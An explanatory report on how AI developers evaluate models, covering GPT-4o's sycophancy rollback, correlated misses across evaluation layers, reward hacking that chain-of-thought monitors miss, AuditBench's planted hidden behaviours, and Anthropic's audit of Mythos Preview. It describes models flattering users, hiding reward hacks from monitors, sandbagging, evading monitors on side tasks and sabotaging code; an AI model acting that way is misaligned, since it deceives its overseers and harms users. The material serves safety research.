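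People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that some employees had also warned earlier that overusing user signals in training could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on those signals because the model was so popular.

The motive for the launch is harder to establish. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises the press reports as saying that management overrode the team's concerns because engagement took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, slightly more cautiously, that performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions. They also show that daily and weekly return rates had become important to the product team by April 2025. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people return because ChatGPT is useful. On the published evidence, the managers gave more weight to favourable user data than to a warning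 from their own specialists, but it is not clear that they understood how sycophantic the model was when they released it.

### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they started returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that on Tuesday afternoon chief executive Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and he hoped paid users would follow later that day.

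Users in the A/B test liked the updated model, but users outside it complained almost immediately. Flattery may be pleasant in a single reply but tiresome after several days, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it relied too much on short-term feedback. Or most people may have liked the update, while a vocal minority did not. OpenAI's account gives no figures from the test that would help decide between these explanations.

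Signs of trouble appeared before the update. In March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company did not see how widespread the problem was.

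The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman conceded that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would therefore have understated the problem, because GG was already sycophantic.

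Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not show the effect of the April update alone, which was in use for only a few days. OpenAI maintains that the role of chatbots in causing such crises is unsettled. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It publicly cited falling use, but *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

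### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates.

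OpenAI had tests for sycophancy by the time GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the new model's main improvements. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy in real conversations had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. Measuring sycophancy in these tests fixed the main weakness of the April test, which had recorded only whether people approved of the replies and kept using the model.

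However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, according to another system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. If the same or a similar scorer also produced the test results, part of the improvement may come from the model learning what that scorer detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice. Human readers who had no part in designing the reward could check for this.

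Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer. The company announced the change, as it had promised to do, and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy over GPT-5's previous personality. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the notice. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported on an update for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%. By March 2026, OpenAI listed sycophancy among its targeted assessments, alongside its broader Model Spec tests.

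There is less evidence about the other promises. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That resembles the alpha phase, but the partners were trying out the model for complex professional work, so their feedback may not show how it treats someone who is lonely or delusional. The promise to block launches is even harder to check from outside, because a company need not announce a release it cancelled.

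Commercial pressure also continued. OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. But in December 2025, with Google gaining ground, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI's models should rank. Schechner and colleagues also report that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, though they do not connect that dispute to sycophancy. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

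Sycophancy has not gone away. In September 2026, *FIGS* tested GPT-6 Astra on 390 scenarios designed to draw out sycophancy, and the model failed 27.4% of them with an ordinary system prompt. With a prompt instructing the model to put accuracy first, the failure rate fell to 3.1%, but it rose from 0.9% to 15.5% on 110 other scenarios where some validation was appropriate.

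## Do the layers miss the same flaws?

Developers use several layers of evaluation in the hope that one will catch what another misses. An extra layer helps little if it tends to miss the same flaws as the others. In the GPT-4o review, for instance, the A/B test added little because it relied on user approval, as the reward did.

### From 0.8% to 10%

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the telephone company checks its assistant with a fixed set of test calls, then expert testers, then a limited trial, and each of these layers misses 20% of flaws. If the layers are independent, a flaw that has passed one is no more likely than any other to pass the next. The first layer passes 20% of flaws, the second passes 20% of those, and the third passes 20% of what is left:

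0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The three layers together miss 0.8% of flaws, or eight in every 1,000.

Now suppose all three layers judge a call by whether the caller sounds satisfied at the end. Some flaws, such as promising a refund that does not exist, leave callers sounding satisfied. These are shared misses, flaws that several layers pass for the same reason. Say they make up 10% of all flaws, and each layer still misses 20% of all flaws overall.

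1. Of 1,000 flaws, 100 pass every layer.
2. Each layer misses 200 flaws in total, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine.
3. If the layers are independent on those 900, all three miss 900 × (1/9)³ of them, or about 1.2.
4. The total is about 101.2 flaws in 1,000, or 10.1%.

For *n* layers of this kind, the joint miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays at 0.1, so adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 10%.

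| Number of layers | All flaws independent | 10% of flaws pass every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.002% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a company that knows only how well each layer does by itself cannot tell which column describes its situation.

In the example, the shared misses also affect which layer is worth adding. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower the miss rate only from 10.12% to 10.01%. The company could instead add a check that looks up promised refunds in its accounts. Even if this check missed 40% of flaws, twice as many as any other layer, the four layers together would miss only about 4%, provided the check also missed 40% of the flaws that the other three all miss.

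### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before anyone evaluated chatbots. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that programs written independently will also fail independently.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested that assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The tests were different for each program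 because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which they had tested far more thoroughly.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One program from Irvine failed only 97 times in the million cases, and in 94 of those one particular program from Virginia failed too.

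About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of the two angles. Knight and Leveson blamed this on the students' grasp of geometry rather than on the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Evaluators of AI systems often have no such assurance that their criterion is right. If it is wrong, every layer that applies it correctly will have the same fault.

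Using two programs instead of one still helped a great deal. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, Knight and Leveson's counts imply that both programs failed in about 13 cases per million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for pairs would have been less than one. The experiment covered only one problem and short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, found clear evidence that separately written versions improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much and no grounds for assuming that the versions fail independently.

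### How layers can do better than independence

Even when programmers work separately, their programs may fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended a model of this effect to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. They showed that such programs are less likely to fail together, and that in theory they can do better than programs whose failures are independent.

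This sounds paradoxical, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose half of the telephone assistant's flaws are rare but obvious, and half are common but subtle. A large automated test misses 10% of the rare flaws and 50% of the subtle ones, or 30% overall. The company adds a second automated test with the same strengths and weaknesses. If the two tests are independent within each group of flaws, they jointly miss

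½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 13%

of all flaws. That is worse than the 9% one would get by multiplying 30% by 30%. Now suppose the company replaces the second test with expert readers, who miss 50% of the rare flaws, because they read few calls, and 10% of the subtle ones. They also miss 30% overall, but the pair jointly misses only

½ × (0.1 × 0.5) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.1) = 5%

The joint miss rate equals the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together across kinds of flaw. Here the covariance is plus four percentage points for the two automated tests and minus four for the test and the readers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to AI models that check software written by other AI models. Ghanem points out that independence is a property of a pair of checks, so the same check may be independent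 of one check and strongly correlated with another.

### Are AI judges independent of each other?

Language models now do much of the work in several layers of evaluation, as simulated users, graders, monitors and auditors. If different models made unrelated mistakes, a developer could easily build a reliable set of layers by using several models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

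similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Similarity is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and rises towards 1 as more of their mistakes coincide. Two different wrong answers to a question count as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

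In a second experiment, nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still statistically significant for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

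The two results suggest that judges will become more alike as models improve, so a panel of them will add less. Goel and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it. They tested only models released by early 2025, and overlapping mistakes on exam questions do not prove that two judges would overlook the same flattery or the same false refund. But the comparison across developers weakens the case for the common precaution of taking the judge from a different company than the model under test.

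Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, provides evidence closer to a safety check by testing gates on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The median correlation between the misses of two language-model judges was 0.43, compared with only 0.014 between those of a judge and a layer of fixed rules.

### Training methods with the same weak points

The methods developers use to make a model behave well can share weaknesses even before any evaluation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined which of seven conditions might cause each of seven such methods to fail. They begin by calculating, as above, that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together.

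Three of the methods are cheap enough to fit easily into current practice:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model applies written principles in place of human raters;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor's labels train a stronger model.

According to Dung and Mai, five conditions could cause all three to fail. Capabilities might advance too far or too suddenly. A model might learn early on to fake good behaviour. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour might make a model misbehave broadly. Judging an answer might be nearly as hard as producing it. Or a model might generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way.

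The methods that differ most from these three tend to have greater drawbacks. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect it to avoid most of the conditions, but also to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to build it. They see more promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly makes both fail.

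Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own judgement. Their table shows whether a condition could defeat a method, but not how likely that is, so counting the entries that methods share does not measure how correlated their failures are. At least one row is also doubtful, because it marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, although Dung and Mai write elsewhere in the paper that it may be prone to both.

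They deliberately left out evaluations, but one of their conditions applies to evaluations too. When judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it, training on judges' feedback and testing by their verdicts will tend to fail on the same answers.

### When the wrong reward weakens the monitor

In the examples so far, the layers have their weaknesses from the start. A wrong objective may also create a new weakness by changing the evidence that a later layer depends on.

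Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often have a second model, called a monitor, read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, October 2026) tested how well this works on models that have learned to exploit a faulty reward. Yan and Hewitt used three tasks, each with a true reward that matched the instruction and a misspecified one that favoured something else. From each of three base models, they trained one version on the true reward, as a control, and another on the misspecified reward. Both versions got the same prompts, so a monitor could not succeed by spotting a suspicious hint in the question. They repeated each training run three times.

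| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward | Reward hacking in controls | Reward hacking after misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging | Score two replies equally when people liked them equally | Prefer the reply from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Coding | Pass all ten tests | Pass some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

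Models trained on the misspecified reward hacked it 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instruction and the reasoning but not the final output. It missed 82% of the outputs that hacked the reward.

The reasoning mostly discussed what the prompt had asked for. On the writing task, a model might reason about staying within the limit and then write three times that length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Both rewards depended only on the output, so training did not directly encourage the reasoning to mention what earned the reward. Replacing a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna helped on the writing and coding tasks, where the reasoning sometimes contained a long list of topics or a draft of the faulty program. It made no real difference on the judging task, because the reasoning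 rarely mentioned Gemini or Claude as a factor.

Yan and Hewitt's monitoring scores were low throughout training, even as the wrong reward made hacking more common. They describe this as a loss of monitorability, but the experiment does not show that the monitor stopped catching hacks it had caught before.

The rewards are also unusually perverse, since few developers would train a model to do the exact opposite of what the prompt asks. To test whether that contradiction explained the result, the researchers repeated the writing task without mentioning a word limit. The models still wrote too much 89% of the time, and monitoring was about as poor as before on average. It improved for one of the three models, whose reasoning listed more of the topics it planned to cover.

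A word counter would have caught every hack on the writing task, because the flaw was plain in the output and missing only from the reasoning. A layer that used different evidence could therefore have found it easily. But somebody would have had to count the words and compare the total with the right limit, and a developer who had mistakenly rewarded long answers might also consider them a good test result.

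Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy that does not require knowing the flaw beforehand. They used another language model to compare high-reward and low-reward outputs and generate guesses about what earned a high reward. They kept the guess that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then retrained the model from the start, adding the guess to half of the prompts, so that the model learned to mention the real reward in its reasoning. After this retraining, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks.

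This requires a second training run and causes more false alarms. Correctly trained judges were affected most, because "aim for an exact tie, whatever the quality" also sounds like a hack, even though it describes the true reward. The guesses may be useful without the second run, because an engineer who reads that the reward favours Gemini's replies regardless of quality has a good reason to stop and fix the reward.

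### Making layers differ

Only criteria from a separate source can catch a flaw that satisfies the criterion the other layers share. If the telephone company's managers define success for the reward, the complaints department could write the criteria for the expert testers, and a consumer group could write those for the trial. Ghanem makes a similar point about software, where a program can pass every check against its specification even if the specification is wrong. He would have the person responsible for the requirement review the specification itself. Using separate sources takes staff time, and the sources may disagree. The complaints department may reject an assistant that the managers consider excellent, and someone has to decide between them. Layers with different criteria also produce more false alarms in total.

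Held-out tests are tests that engineers never use to train a model or to choose between versions of it. Engineers who keep test questions out of the training data can easily overlook the effect of choosing a version by its test score. Suppose 20 versions of the assistant all mishandle 10% of calls, and the company allows at most five bad calls in a test of 100. Any one version has about a 6% chance of passing. But if the engineers test all 20 and release the one with the best score, it has about a 70% chance of passing, assuming that the versions' results are independent. On 100 fresh calls, the chosen version would still mishandle about ten.

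Fresh calls will not expose a wrong criterion unless the company also judges them by a measure it has not used for training or selection. For example, it could use solved problems and caller ratings to train the assistant and choose between versions, and look at repeat calls only once, just before release. But engineers then cannot use the most trustworthy measurement to improve the product, because if they see a bad result, change the assistant and run the test again, they have begun to select on it. To keep such a test, the company has to restrict who sees the results and pay for new material at intervals. Ghanem recommends that organisations treat the test cases they use to measure independence as sensitive and rotate them, because anyone who learns them can optimise against them.

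Different evidence can help even when two layers share a criterion, as the word counter shows. The telephone company's accounts and its records of repeat calls do not depend on how convincing a transcript sounds, but they arrive late, and customers live with the faults until then. Fixed rules are fast and cheap to run, and Yang's result suggests that they complement AI judges well, but they catch only the flaws that somebody thought to write a rule for. Examining a model's internal activity requires access to the model and specialists who can interpret that activity.

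Changing the evaluator may help less than it seems to, because two AI judges from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and a person who sees the machine's verdict first may adopt it. Ghanem suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, though he presents the benefit as a hypothesis with only indirect support. This takes reviewers longer, and experts are expensive. Software teams face a similar problem, since writing *N* independent versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced this cost, but the cheaper versions may not be independent. According to Ghanem, two groups repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in 2026, and both found that the programs often failed together.

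### Checking for overlap

Developers can test whether their layers miss the same flaws by running every layer on the same set of known flaws and counting how many get past them all. In the example at the start, 50 flaws would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. The chance that none of the 50 would get past all three layers is about 67% if the layers are independent, but about 0.5% with the shared misses.

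For the much stricter reliability targets of life-critical software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. A developer that claims its evaluation layers almost never all miss the same flaw would face the same difficulty, because a few shared misses could account for nearly all the real risk and never appear in the sample.

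The choice of flaws matters even more than their number. Most flaws on a company's list are there because some layer caught them, so they can't be flaws that every layer missed. Knight and Leveson noticed the same problem in earlier experiments, which had treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it and so could not detect an error that both had made. They avoided it by using a 28th program to supply the right answers. Nobody has such a program for a chatbot's behaviour, but researchers can plant a flaw in a model, so that they know it is there, and see which layers find it. This tests the layers only on the kinds of flaw that researchers think to plant.

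## How often do audits find a behaviour that was planted?

Auditors who find nothing wrong with a model usually cannot tell whether it is sound or they missed something. Researchers can remove that doubt by training a flaw into the model without telling the auditors about it, then counting how often the auditors miss it.

The early exercises of this kind were contests between people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward. In the other, auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose. Such contests take a lot of skilled people's time, and participants cannot repeat one because they already know the answer. They also involved too few models and teams to show which auditing methods work best.

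### Fifty-six models with one hidden behaviour each

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. The models are versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

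The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript training, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For document training, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents instead of demonstrations. The documents described invented evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour. A model trained on documents in which PRISM-4 flatters people starts to flatter them when told that it is PRISM-4.

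Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions, removed the confessions from the replies, and trained the models on the results. In the milder version of this training, the model learned to imitate the cleaned replies. In the harsher version, which used a method called KTO, it also learned to avoid the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession make 56 models.

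The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the target, and in most trials it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it must narrow its findings to ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counts the run as a success if any of the ten describes the planted behaviour specifically enough. Each set of tools gets 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

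| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model the beginning of a document, such as an internal memo, and letting it continue outside the usual chat format. A model that has learned to hide a secret as an assistant may reveal it in a memo. Sampling user messages means having the model write the user's side of the conversation. A prefilled reply begins with words the investigator chose, such as "my real goal is to". These three tools did better than chat only when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

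Petri is an auditing tool that turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations with a model. The researchers ran it with its standard scenarios and gave the investigator the 50 most worrying transcripts. They also used honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers.

### Success depends on how the behaviour was planted

The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the harsher training. Helper-assisted text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% with the harsher. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of about 31% on transcript-trained models.

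A document-trained model learned its behaviour from documents, so it is not very surprising that asking it to continue documents brings the behaviour out. For the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with the harsher training, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better. A company that tested its auditing tools only on document-trained models would greatly overestimate how well they work.

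Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has gone wrong by accident. A model with a flaw caused by a bad reward is probably more like the transcript-trained models, since it learns the flaw by acting rather than by reading a description of itself. Sheshadri and colleagues do not claim to know, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

The type of behaviour mattered too. With chat alone, the investigator recognised a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With the Petri transcripts, it recognised the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Deference often takes several turns to appear, and Petri's conversations are long. The two methods complement each other, although Petri's overall average is lower.

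These differences limit what a developer gains by repeating an audit. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in just one of 16 runs with chat alone. Suppose a company audits two models, one with a behaviour that chat finds in 60 of 64 runs and one with a behaviour it finds in one of 16. The average success rate is 50%, so two independent audits might seem to leave a 25% chance of missing a behaviour twice. The real figure is

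½ × (4/64)² + ½ × (15/16)² ≈ 44%

because the second audit mostly finds the behaviour that the first has already found.

### Why good tools did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check barely helped the investigator, or made it perform worse. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

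Investigator agents never called plain text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper-assisted version reliably revealed the behaviour of some document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on those models. Agents also wasted prefilled replies on openings that the model would probably have produced anyway.

A noisy tool can mislead an investigator. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and agents used their limited budget to investigate them. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their messages to pursue Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with flattery or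 invented citations.

Agents sometimes had the right evidence but did not think of the right explanation. One planted behaviour was to respond to impossible programming problems with code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into interpretable features found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was exactly the planted behaviour, but agents recorded it as sycophancy.

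The same feature tool did help with the model that was sceptical of regulation, raising success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. It found features about AI governance, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. A clue seems to be most useful when it identifies a topic the investigator can ask about.

### What a clean audit is worth

A detection rate is the chance that an audit finds a flaw if the model has one. A developer deciding on a release wants to know something else, which is the chance that the model has a flaw when the audit has found nothing. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it needs a prior, the probability of a flaw before the audit. If the prior is *p*, the detection rate is *d*, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

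P(flawed, given a clean audit) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 50 of 1,000 models (5%) are flawed, an audit that detects 35.5% of flaws passes about 32 of the flawed models and all 950 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 3.3% chance (32 in 982) of being flawed.

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit, 5% prior | Same, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5% | 3.3% | 39% |
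| 58% | 2.2% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.26% | 4.8% |

With chat alone, a clean audit lowers the odds that a model is flawed by only about a third. Even with the best tool in AuditBench, more than two fifths of the original odds remain. The prior, meaning the probability of a flaw before the audit, matters just as much. A model with a 50% prior is more likely to be flawed after passing an audit with a 95% detection rate than a model with a 5% prior is after passing one with a 35.5% detection rate. Developers have no good way to measure the prior for a new model, so two people may draw very different conclusions from the same clean audit without either making a mistake.

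If the best tool also flagged 10% of sound models, a flagged model would have only a 23% chance of being flawed, and the developer would need to investigate further to find out. A clean audit would leave a 2.4% chance of a flaw, about the same as if there were no false alarms. AuditBench provides no false-alarm rate because all its models have a planted behaviour.

### Why these rates do not carry over to frontier models

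The experiment's design inflates the success rates. The investigator's instructions stated that the model had a planted behaviour, listed things that did not count, and urged it to keep looking even after it thought it had succeeded. Auditors of a new model do not know whether there is anything to find. The investigator also had ten guesses and needed only one to be right, with no penalty for wrong ones. A release team that received ten alarming hypotheses about every model would have to check them all.

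The planted behaviours are also artificial. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow theme leaves traces in its internal activity that can be fairly easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

Other features make the rates too low. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that worked alone on a limited budget, whereas a developer can use its strongest model, spend far more and have people follow up the leads. But the model being audited may also be stronger, and better at concealment, than a version of Llama trained to keep one secret. It is not clear which of these effects is larger, so the figures are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating a frontier developer's miss rate.

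Even in a controlled experiment, the researchers did not at first know everything that was wrong with their models. In the first version of the models with the harsher training against confession, some replies continued into an invented user message. This happened because, on average, 11.2% of the training examples mistakenly had the model write a user's message instead of its own. The researchers discovered the problem after the audits, when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

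### Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview has no hidden goal

A frontier developer has to use this kind of evidence to draw conclusions about a real model. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's reasons for thinking it would probably have noticed if the model were secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

The report distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model behaves like a single agent whose wrong goal influences most of what it does, even if the effects are usually invisible. A model with context-dependent misalignment is safe on nearly all inputs but behaves harmfully on certain unusual ones. Anthropic considers the coherent kind more dangerous, because such a model could recognise the best opportunities for harm and coordinate small steps over many conversations. But it should be easier to find, since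 it could reveal itself in far more situations.

Anthropic starts from a moderately strong expectation that its training would not produce a coherent wrong goal, based on earlier models and on monitoring during training. The audit and a period of internal use then found no sign of one. That leaves three possibilities:

1. The model has no unknown dangerous tendency.
2. It has one and deliberately hid it.
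3. It has one, but nothing in the audit or in internal use brought it out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

The case against deliberate hiding is based on the model's poor ability to keep secrets. In one test, the model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier Claude models almost never did. In another, an investigator tries to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could protect it reliably. In a third, the model must take a harmless action at a specific low rate, as a saboteur might to avoid attention. Without an obvious source of randomness or a ready-made strategy, the models never took the action.

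A model that wanted to seem harmless could fail these tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because the side-task results fit the trend from earlier models, and a model faking its score would have to match that trend without mentioning the plan in its reasoning. But Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on the password and low-rate tests, a result Anthropic calls surprising. In one transcript from a different evaluation, the model deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious. The tests may also underestimate its ability because the secret is written in the prompt, and the model may be more likely to mention such a secret than a goal it acquired in training.

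A mistake in training adds some uncertainty. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the software that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning, which was not supposed to affect the reward. Anthropic does not know whether this taught the model what to leave out of its reasoning.

Anthropic relies on internal use to address the third possibility. Staff gave the model real work that probably included opportunities for the harms that worry the company, and because the work was real, there was no test for the model to recognise. This mainly leaves behaviour whose trigger did not occur during that use. The trigger could belong to a backdoor planted by someone who tampered with the training data, or it could be a new internal tool that puts the model in unfamiliar situations.

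An example with invented numbers shows how a clean audit changes the risk. Suppose that before the audit, a model has a 2% chance of having a coherent wrong goal and a 3% chance of having a narrow, context-dependent one, and that the audit would detect 95% of the first kind and 30% of the second. A clean audit lowers those chances to about 0.1% and 2.2%. The total risk falls from 5% to about 2.3%, and almost all of what remains is of the narrow kind.

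### What Anthropic's own exercises found

Anthropic counts four exercises in which it tested its auditing process on deliberately misaligned models, and it reports success in all but the latest. In the latest exercise, the model used a memory file that persisted across sessions, and it began putting bugs into code only after several sessions with the same file. The audit missed this behaviour, which the researchers had chosen because it was hard for an audit to detect, though they had not trained the model to deny it. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected the sabotage, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it.

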